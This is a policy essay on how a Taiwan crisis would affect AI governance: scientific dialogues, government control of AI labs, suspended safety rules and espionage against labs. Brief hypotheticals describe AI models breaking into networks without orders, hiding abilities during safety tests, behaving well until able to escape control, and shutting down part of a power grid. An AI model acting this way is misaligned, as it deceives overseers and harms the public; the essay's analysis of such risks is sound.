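After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western institutions cut most of their scientific ties with Russia. Within days, Germany froze scientific cooperation and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology left a university it had helped to create near Moscow. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, let its agreement with Russia expire only in November 2024, which affected about 500 scientists, but it kept a separate agreement with an international institute in the Russian town of Dubna. The International Space Station and the ITER fusion project continued because each side depended on equipment that the other supplied.

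Russian scientists also faced prosecution at home. The authorities arrested three specialists in hypersonic flight from one institute in Siberia and charged them with treason. Colleagues protested in an open letter that the institute had checked the men's papers and conference talks for secrets in advance. Courts later sentenced two of the three to 14 and 15 years in prison. Such cases may lead other scientists to turn down foreign invitations even when no one forbids them to accept.

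### Who could stop the AI dialogues

Governments often want informal contacts most when official relations are worst, which is a reason to expect such contacts to survive a crisis. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Washington suspended the commission that handled much of its official cooperation with Moscow. The Dartmouth organisers then revived their main conference, which had not met for more than 20 years. But they first sought support at high levels of both governments, which suggests that even informal contacts depend on official approval. In 1959, Cousins had travelled to Moscow with Eisenhower's blessing, and a Soviet organiser whom Stewart cites believed the idea was approved only because Khrushchev personally intervened.

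The sceptics are therefore right that contacts between scientists need permission, at least from the more controlling state. But these contacts can outlast official talks, because a government may have reasons to allow them. Beijing could cancel the official AI dialogue to punish Washington and still let the Tsinghua experts meet Americans, since it gains information from the meetings and concedes nothing by allowing them. In 2022, it left academic exchanges off its list of suspensions.

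A quarantine of Taiwan would probably leave some Track 2 meetings in place. An invasion would be more like Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when Western universities and funders pressed scientists to cut ties with Russia as much as governments did. American scientists who had kept working with Russians through many earlier disputes refused to while Russia was bombing Ukrainian cities. They might well refuse to work with Chinese scientists if China invaded Taiwan.

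Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for companies that treat that knowledge as a trade secret, a difficulty the physicists of 1962 mostly did not face. Under American export law, telling a foreigner about a controlled technology can also count as an export, although published research is generally exempt. Companies and scientific societies that are unsure of the rules tend to cut contact before finding out what is allowed. In May 2019, soon after Washington restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei, the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within a week, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. During a war, that clarification might not come. If the government also imposed secrecy on the AI companies, their staff might need official permission to attend meetings with foreign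 scientists.

Early in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Meeting in Singapore or Europe can remove the need for an American visa, but it would not help if China barred its researchers from leaving the country. Video calls do not require travel, although both countries' security services might be listening.

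A dialogue would be more likely to survive if the same small group met several times a year, so that one cancelled conference did not end it. It would also help to meet in a third country, raise money from several sources and discuss only published research. While relations are good, the organisers could ask both governments to promise to allow the meetings to continue in a crisis. The promise would not be binding, but universities and companies that were nervous about taking part could show it to their lawyers.

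Some of these measures would make the meetings less useful. In the earlier example, an American model breaks into a Chinese government network during a blockade. A Chinese scientist who trusted an American colleague might ask whether a model could really have done this without orders. A university professor would be free to explain that similar accidents had happened in tests. But only the company's engineers would have records of what this model had done, and they would be the least able to speak with the Chinese scientist.

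## Government control and secrecy at the leading AI companies

A government that expects war will want to know what its AI companies have built, to decide who may use it and to hide it from the enemy. Independent testers, regulators and journalists would then find it harder to check the companies' claims about their models. The American government took several steps in this direction during 2026, even though there was no military crisis with China, and the courts' response gives some idea of what would restrain it during such a crisis.

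### What securitization means

Political scientists call the process securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority, usually a political leader, declares that an issue threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state, and that ordinary rules must therefore give way. The attempt succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it, which might be the public, a legislature or the officials who would have to carry out the emergency measures. The threat does not have to be real, and leaders ignore plenty of real threats. Buzan and his colleagues generally regard securitization as a failure of normal politics, because emergency decisions are debated less.

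Governments can nationalize a company, hire it for military work, or restrict who can reach its buildings and computers, all through ordinary procedures. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10% in Intel, mostly by converting grants into shares, without suspending any laws. Anthropic's early work for the Pentagon was also routine. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and won an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

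An AI company with a military contract can still let outsiders test its other models, and one under guard can still admit approved testers. But outsiders have no good way to insist on scrutiny once a government has persuaded people that scrutiny itself endangers the country.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, since 2024. By January 2026 the company's terms allowed uses including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security and shutting it out of defence work. Or he might treat it as essential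 to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

After Anthropic refused, on 27 February Trump accused it of putting American lives at risk and told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label. This was nearly a standard example of attempted securitization, but the courts have disagreed about whether to accept it.

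On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views. The government had already conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a parallel designation under a broader 2018 law. In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

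The second ruling could affect every AI company that trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the label "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

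The designation remains in force. The Pentagon planned to replace Claude in its classified work (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

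Earlier in the same case, in April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the litigation continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against interfering with the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". A war with China over Taiwan would be a far larger conflict, so judges would probably defer to the government even more. Anthropic could still win the case, but perhaps only after the crisis was over.

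### What a president could order in a crisis

No single American law lets the president take charge of an AI company. The table lists the main steps available, from routine purchasing to outright control.

| Step | Legal basis | What it permits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Defense Production Act (1950) | Makes a company fill defence orders before other work | Companies may refuse orders for things they do not supply |
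| Classification | Executive Order 13526 (2009) | Restricts information that the government owns, commissions or controls | Does not cover a company's independent research |
| Invention secrecy | Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | Keeps a patent application secret | Companies can avoid it by not applying for a patent |
| Staff vetting | Rules for contractors with classified work | Keeps uncleared staff away from that work | Needs a classified contract |
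| Limits on foreign nationals | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Requires a licence before foreigners receive controlled technology | May not cover remote use of a model |
| Direct control | A wartime seizure law, or a new one | Lets the government run a company or its facilities | Needs authority from Congress |

The Pentagon could use a priority order to put its own training run ahead of a company's commercial customers. Forcing a company to remove a model's safety limits would be harder, because the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that it has never sold a version of Claude without restrictions. No court has settled this, because Hegseth chose the supply chain label instead.

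The same Act can also increase government scrutiny. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to make companies report their safety tests and largest training runs. Trump cancelled that requirement in January 2025.

The limit on classification would have little effect once a company joined a government project, because officials could classify whatever the project produced. The main exception to the limit is nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out independently. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, and would be most likely to do so during a war. About 6,000 invention secrecy orders are in force, but these would matter much less because AI companies keep their most valuable methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them.

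Vetting gives the government strong control over who can work at a company, because foreign citizens normally cannot get a security clearance and courts almost never overturn a refusal. Vetting is also slow, so if a crisis lasted six months and clearances took a year, a company would have to exclude many of its researchers or wait until the crisis had passed.

The US government has already tried to restrict foreign nationals' access to AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government was concerned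 about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic thought the flaw was minor and said other companies' models could do the same things. An official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's response to the problem.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) questions the legal basis for the controls. The Commerce Department had advised companies for years that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress is considering a bill that would give the department power over such use. One Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. On 26 June the department let selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again, and it lifted the remaining restrictions four days later (Miller, 2026, *Trump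 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The episode lasted 18 days, too short for the courts to settle much.

The government did not publish its order or follow the usual regulatory steps of publishing a draft and taking public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent private letters of this kind to chip exporters, but never one this broad. Such secrecy fits the account given by Buzan and his colleagues, in which officials can act without making the case for each measure once people have accepted that a whole field is a matter of national security.

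The order also changed how companies saw a supposedly voluntary arrangement. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order inviting companies to work with the government before releasing their most capable models. Anthropic had given officials a preview of its model, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) raises the question of how voluntary such reviews can be when export controls may follow. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

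American law limits direct government control of companies more than other forms of intervention. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A provision of the 1948 draft law that is still in force lets a president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but it covers "articles or materials", which may not include AI models.

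Congress could quickly give the government the authority it lacks to control AI companies. It passed the Defense Production Act less than three months after the Korean War began. Government control could also outlast the crisis. A 1916 law let President Woodrow Wilson take over the railways in December 1917, and the government kept them until March 1920, about 16 months after the fighting ended. If it kept control of AI companies for as long, outsiders could remain unable to scrutinize them properly well after a Taiwan crisis ended.

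### China's equivalent powers

Beijing would need fewer new powers. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and a 2010 defence mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property. The Communist Party has committees inside large companies, and state bodies own small "golden shares" in some of them, including a 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary that comes with a board seat. Chinese courts answer to the party, so no Chinese company could expect to win a case like Anthropic's.

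Outsiders know less about Chinese companies' internal safety work, but they can examine many Chinese models because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights. Beijing could order the companies to stop. Foreign researchers would then lose their best way of finding out what Chinese AI can do.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Companies may also accept secrecy without being ordered to. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses that the two companies had separately found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. They reported the findings to the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and have not named the affected algorithms.

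There was good reason for this secrecy, since publishing a way to break encryption before anyone can replace it would help criminals and spies. The companies said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and urged everyone to move to newer standards without those flaws. No one suspended a law or seized anything, so the episode was not securitization in the full sense.

Outsiders had to depend on a few officials and companies for information. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries of encryption flaws a significant threat, but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other agencies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi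 and Kay, 2026) describes how the companies and the administration then worked together to calm the markets.

Anthropic had been more open in the summer, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders can easily check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. But neither attack affected systems in use, so the danger of the December findings may explain the difference better than government pressure does.

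In a crisis, the same kind of consultation would extend to findings that the public has more reason to hear about. Suppose a company discovered, in the third month of a blockade, that its newest model was hiding some of its abilities during safety tests. Other companies would need to know, since their models might be doing the same. But officials might want to keep the discovery quiet because it would show China that an important American system was unreliable.

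### What outside evaluators and staff would lose

Outside scrutiny of American AI companies grew in 2026, even as the government became more involved in their work. The nonprofit METR, which tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, has had unusual access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR (2026) also reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version after the review.

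In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

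Both arrangements are voluntary, and a crisis could end them even if neither company wanted that. If officials classified work on a new model, the evaluators would need clearances to see it. An order like the one in June could exclude evaluators who were not American. Officials would also take over decisions about redactions, and an evaluator who ignored those decisions could go to prison. METR might keep access to older commercial models but lose access to the most important ones.

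Employees would also have trouble warning the public. Someone who leaves an AI company today may risk a lawsuit by revealing its secrets, but revealing classified information can be a crime. Many people with access to classified information must also submit their writing for review before publishing it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without approval, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. An employee with a clearance could still complain to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, so a warning might reach a few powerful people, but it would not reach other companies or the public.

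Secrecy can also keep safety information from the people who need it. Richard Feynman recalls in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985) that the army told workers at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium, little about what they were handling. They did not know that storing too much uranium together could set off a nuclear reaction. A visiting physicist noticed the danger, and the scientists at Los Alamos insisted on explaining it to the plant's staff. In 1949 the Hanford plutonium plant deliberately released radioactive iodine over Washington State in a secret experiment, and people living nearby did not learn of it until 1986.

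In 1988, Congress created an independent board to oversee safety at nuclear weapons plants. Its staff can see classified information, and it publishes many of its recommendations. A similar board for AI could preserve some scrutiny in a crisis, but it would need to be set up, and its staff given security clearances, before the crisis began.

Government priorities could displace the companies' own even if the evaluators stayed. Anthropic already cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. The government version's monitoring cannot block requests, and it records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. The ban on autonomous warfare was only a promise in a contract. In a war, the Pentagon would have more reason to demand that companies drop such promises, and could ask them to use their computing power for military tasks instead of safety tests.

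### The case for government control

Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military cannot rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. The argument is strongest in wartime, when an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how the country fights. Government control could also make AI safer. Intelligence agencies know more than most companies about stopping foreign spies, and a single national project would end the race among American companies to release the next model first.

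A single project would not end the race with China, however. By pooling America's chips, it could train a larger model than any company could alone, even during a blockade.

The greatest advantage of government control may be the power to order a stop. In June the Commerce Department cut off worldwide access to two leading models with one letter, faster than any treaty or new law could have. But the order only restricted access and did not stop Anthropic from training new models. Officials were also worried about foreigners misusing the models, and a government at war would act on that worry much more readily than on the fear that its own best system might escape control.

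The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Its scientists had feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but by late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was far from building one. The American government had complete control of the project and could have halted it, but continued the work. Joseph Rotblat, who left that December, was one of the very few scientists to quit on grounds of conscience.

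A government would be more likely to use its power to stop AI development if the law already set out when it should. In its June statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the June order had no published criteria. In peacetime, Congress could set criteria that cover training as well as release, and give the decision to officials who would not be responsible for winning a war.

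## The suspension of domestic limits on AI

A government that wanted faster AI progress in wartime could free companies from existing limits rather than take them over. It usually would not need to repeal any rules, because officials can waive a rule, ignore breaches of it or rely on an exemption already in its text.

### The limits in force in December 2026

The United States has no federal law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposed such a law in September 2026 and that Congress was at an impasse. State legislatures have acted, but mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions.

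California's SB 53 is the main exception. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. However, the law lets each company choose its own limits and loosen them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

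The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which mainly govern what content a model may generate, require a security assessment before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion.

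The newest American limit is the accord that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the accord calls for four layers of protection: controls on each model, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord.

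In December the companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work. Several of the same companies agreed that week to ten further principles, which LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, traces to a meeting with King Charles III.

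| Limit | Who can enforce it | An easy way to suspend it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Do the work under a federal contract that conflicts with it |
| EU AI Act | European Commission and national authorities | Keep the system for military use only |
| China's generative AI rules | Chinese regulators | Do not offer the system to the public |
| Company safety policies | Mostly the company itself | Invoke a competitor clause, or publish a new version |
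| White House accord | Nobody | Miss a deadline |

### Exemptions, waivers and non-enforcement

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the Pentagon hired a company to build a model and forbade it to publish anything about the work, California could not require a report. Many companies already have relationships with the military that could lead to such a contract. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that eight AI companies agreed in May to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks.

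The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" keeps the exemption fairly narrow, because the Act still covers a model that a company also sells to European businesses. China's rules do not apply to organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they have never restrained military research. A crisis would probably make Beijing stricter about what chatbots tell people and leave military research as unrestricted as before.

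Emergency waivers reach further than exemptions but are harder to justify. In a state of emergency, California's governor may "suspend any regulatory statute" if complying with it would hinder the response. Governor Gavin Newsom used this power in January 2025 to lift environmental reviews for people rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires. New York's governor can suspend laws for 30 days at a time. Either governor would struggle to argue that safety reports from AI companies hindered the response to a blockade of Taiwan, though a cyberattack on the state's power grid would make the argument easier. The AI Act lets national authorities put a high-risk system into use before it has passed the usual checks, for "exceptional reasons of public security". That waiver does not cover the duties of companies that make general-purpose models.

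Officials can also decline to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending that instruction for a year while he arranged a sale. This was a national security law aimed at a Chinese company, and the failure to enforce it suggests that a statute gives little protection when the executive dislikes it.

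Trump does not control enforcement of SB 53, which falls to California's attorney general, and a Democrat in that office might be glad to defy him. But suing a company that was helping to defend American ships would be less popular. The European Commission also has reasons for caution. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank Chatham House, finds that fear of an American backlash has already helped to turn the EU away from safety and towards competitiveness. Europe would need American goodwill even more during a war.

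Some federal arrangements could lapse without the public noticing. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026) asked Trump to publish the framework under which the government reviews frontier models before release. If officials dropped part of a confidential framework during a crisis, the public would have no published text to compare with the new practice.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

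Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

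Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) divides safety measures into two groups. Anthropic expects to carry out the first group whatever its rivals do, including regular risk reports and its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The second group is more ambitious and consists of recommendations for the whole industry, and the policy says that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also makes commitments meant to keep it in line with those recommendations when it is "confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

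When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind said more loosely in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

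A Taiwan crisis would affect these clauses differently. OpenAI would need evidence that a rival had released something dangerous, but Chinese companies might stop releasing anything. Anthropic's commitments could lapse for lack of evidence, since it could hardly be confident about companies in a hostile country once they stopped publishing their models. This would be a cascade, because the Chinese companies' secrecy would weaken Anthropic's restraint.

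Some people think Anthropic gave up little that it had really promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite, points out that earlier versions had always warned that key commitments might be dropped if rivals did not match them, but accepts that Anthropic let people believe it was "binding ourselves to the mast". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, approves of the honesty but concludes that the company has basically given up hard commitments. Anthropic (2026) has also clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. That would be hard to do in wartime, when the Pentagon might see a pause as abandoning the country.

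The pledge to pause disappeared in peacetime because of commercial competition. As with official talks, this safeguard's chance of failing without a crisis is much higher than the 3% in the earlier illustration.

### The loss of political attention

The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. A blockade would give Congress more urgent work, so the steps would probably stay voluntary. If one began in mid-January 2027, a company could miss the deadline at the end of the month and few people would notice.

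Laws that have not yet taken effect are especially easy to suspend, because postponing them disrupts nothing. In September 1914, a few weeks into the First World War, Britain's Parliament suspended two laws it was still enacting, one on self-government for Ireland and one ending the official status of the Church in Wales. The Welsh law took effect in 1920, but the Irish one never did. Even without a war, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 until as late as December 2027.

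### Which rules came back after earlier wars

| Limit | How a war loosened it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| British trade unions' rules on who could do skilled work | Parliament suspended them in munitions factories in 1915 | Parliament made employers restore them in 1919 |
| Free speech in the United States | Congress made much criticism of the war a crime in 1917 and 1918 | Congress repealed the 1918 Sedition Act but kept the 1917 Espionage Act |
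| US antitrust law | From 1942, prosecutors postponed cases that the armed forces thought would slow production | Prosecutors could resume them, because Congress had extended the time limits |
| US ship inspection laws | In 1942, Congress let the armed forces demand waivers | The rules returned, but a similar waiver power from 1950 still exists |
| Japanese Americans' right not to be held without charge | The government detained about 120,000 people from 1942 | The last camp closed in 1946, and Congress apologised in 1988 |
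| Germany's nuclear phase-out | Germany postponed closing its last three reactors after Russia cut gas supplies in 2022 | The reactors closed in April 2023, three and a half months late |

Six cases are too few to show how often suspended rules return, but they suggest what helps. British unions gave up their rules in exchange for a promise of restoration, and they were strong enough after the war to make sure it was kept. The German law that kept the reactors open also set the date for their closure, and the Greens, who had campaigned against nuclear power for decades, were in the government. Germany also brought coal plants back into use that winter and retired them again in the spring of 2024.

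The measures that lasted were mostly useful to security agencies. American prosecutors still use the Espionage Act, now mainly against people who leak secrets. The power to waive shipping laws has been useful after hurricanes.

AI safety rules have no defender as strong as the British unions of 1919, and neither the accord nor the company policies have a clause that would restore a suspended promise on a fixed date. Even restored rules may come too late. British factories operated without the unions' rules for about four years without permanent harm to the unions, but in four years without limits, AI companies could build systems that no later rule could control.

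### Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs gives the best-known reason to expect emergency measures to last. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) he argues that the American government grew in each great crisis of the twentieth century, including both world wars, and then shrank, but never to the size it would otherwise have been. He compares this to a ratchet. New agencies, and the businesses that profit from them, defend the new powers. Courts that approved a measure in wartime leave a precedent for the next emergency. People also get used to the measures. Employers still withhold income tax from most Americans' wages, a practice that began in 1943 to pay for the war.

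Federal spending shows the pattern only faintly. It rose from about 10% of the economy in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% in 1948. Higgs would reply that what a government may do matters more than how much it spends, and that spending figures capture little of this. Sweden is harder for him to explain, because it stayed out of both world wars and still built a larger state than the United States did.

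Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule dispute the idea as it applies to civil liberties in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003). They argue that if every war had permanently removed some freedom, Americans would have very little left, yet they are in many ways freer than they were a century ago. They also think the theory never properly explains why the public and the courts would stop correcting a measure once the danger had passed.

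Expiry dates do not reliably keep emergency measures temporary. In October 2001, after the 11 September attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

Higgs's argument applies only partly to AI. He explained why governments keep new powers, but the worry here is mainly that companies would stay free of old limits. Taken at face value, the ratchet implies more government control over AI companies after a war. The argument does support a worry about limits on the government itself. If, during a crisis, the Pentagon made companies drop their bans on using AI for mass surveillance, it would be unlikely to give up that use afterwards.

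### When a crisis tightens control

Wars have produced some of the strictest controls on technology. In October 1917 the US Congress made it illegal to manufacture, sell or possess explosives without a licence for the rest of the war. American authorities shut down amateur radio in both world wars. In February 1942 they stopped civilian car production so that factories could make weapons, and they soon rationed petrol, mainly to save rubber.

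A government at war might similarly license frontier AI or ration chips, and either could stop dozens of companies from training large models. But the explosives law was meant to keep dynamite away from German saboteurs, and it did nothing to slow the army's own use of explosives. Wartime AI licences would probably also restrict who could have a powerful model without doing much to ensure that the government's own model was safe.

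Armed forces sometimes discover that a safety rule helps them. Early in the First World War, British munitions factories ignored the usual limits on hours and worked people 70 hours a week or more. A government committee then found that tired workers made no more shells than rested ones, and ministers cut back Sunday work. A commander whose AI system kept attacking the wrong targets would have a similar reason to want it tested. Commanders would have much less reason to want tests for dangers that don't show up on the battlefield, such as a model that behaves well until it has the chance to escape control.

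Wilkinson and colleagues make the most hopeful case. They argue that international rules on AI are close to impossible at present, but that a crisis might allow them by making inaction too damaging and weakening those who would veto a deal. They draw on three cases. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to much stronger bank regulation. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in about a day, led Britain to centralise its response to cyberattacks but changed little internationally. COVID-19 killed millions of people but produced hardly any lasting international arrangements.

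From these cases they conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce good rules if it harms all the major powers equally, nobody can shift the blame, the experts involved already have authority, and suitable institutions already exist. They want governments to draft agreements in advance. Governments agreed quickly on the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of powerful greenhouse gases, because a full draft had been ready for years.

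The paper is about crises that AI causes, and a Taiwan crisis would not meet most of its criteria. China and the United States would suffer different harms, each would blame the other, and the experts with the most authority would be generals. Weaker vetoes, which the paper counts as a benefit of crises, would also make existing limits easier to remove, because the people who normally object to dropping a safety rule would lose influence too. Some of the crises in the paper involved an enemy. Officials later attributed WannaCry to a group linked to North Korea, and the changes the paper lists after the attacks of 11 September 2001 include financial monitoring and security cooperation. After both attacks, governments mainly strengthened their defences against attackers rather than limiting their own technology.

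Public opinion would probably follow the same pattern. If an AI system causes a disaster, people see the technology as the threat, and slowing down feels safe. But they see AI as part of their defence when a rival state causes the crisis, and a limit that binds only their own side seems to help the enemy. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union and Western countries agreed on two conventions about nuclear accidents within five months. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, alarmed Americans wanted to go faster, and Congress created NASA within a year. The contrast is imperfect because Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted better relations with the West in 1986.

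The two kinds of crisis could also arrive together. Suppose an American AI system shuts down part of the Texas power grid in the second month of a blockade. Congress might demand limits it had refused for years if the public believes the system malfunctioned, but remove the few that exist if the public believes China sabotaged it. The early evidence could fit either explanation, and sabotage would be far less embarrassing for both the government and the company behind the system.

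## Espionage and sabotage against AI companies during a crisis

Chinese state hackers have spent years getting into the networks that run American infrastructure, so Americans would have some reason to suspect China if the power failed during a blockade of Taiwan. The same hackers could go after AI companies. If someone steals a model's weights, the company can no longer control who uses the stolen copy or with what limits, so a theft can undo precautions unrelated to security.

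### Five kinds of attack

| Attack | Who can do it | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing model weights | Mainly intelligence services, perhaps with an employee's help | A finished model, without the cost of training it |
| Stealing research ideas | Employees, visitors, and hackers who can read staff messages | Knowledge that helps to build the next model |
| Copying a model by querying it | Any company that can open accounts | A cheaper model with some of the original's skills |
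| Hiding in networks for later use | Patient state hackers | The option to spy or cause damage later |
| Disrupting data centres or their power | States, and armed groups within range | Delay to a rival |

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) argues that weights are easier to protect than a model's design because they form a very large file that few people need to copy. A company can keep the file in a few places and limit how fast data leaves them. If the file were two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte a second, stealing it would take 23 days.

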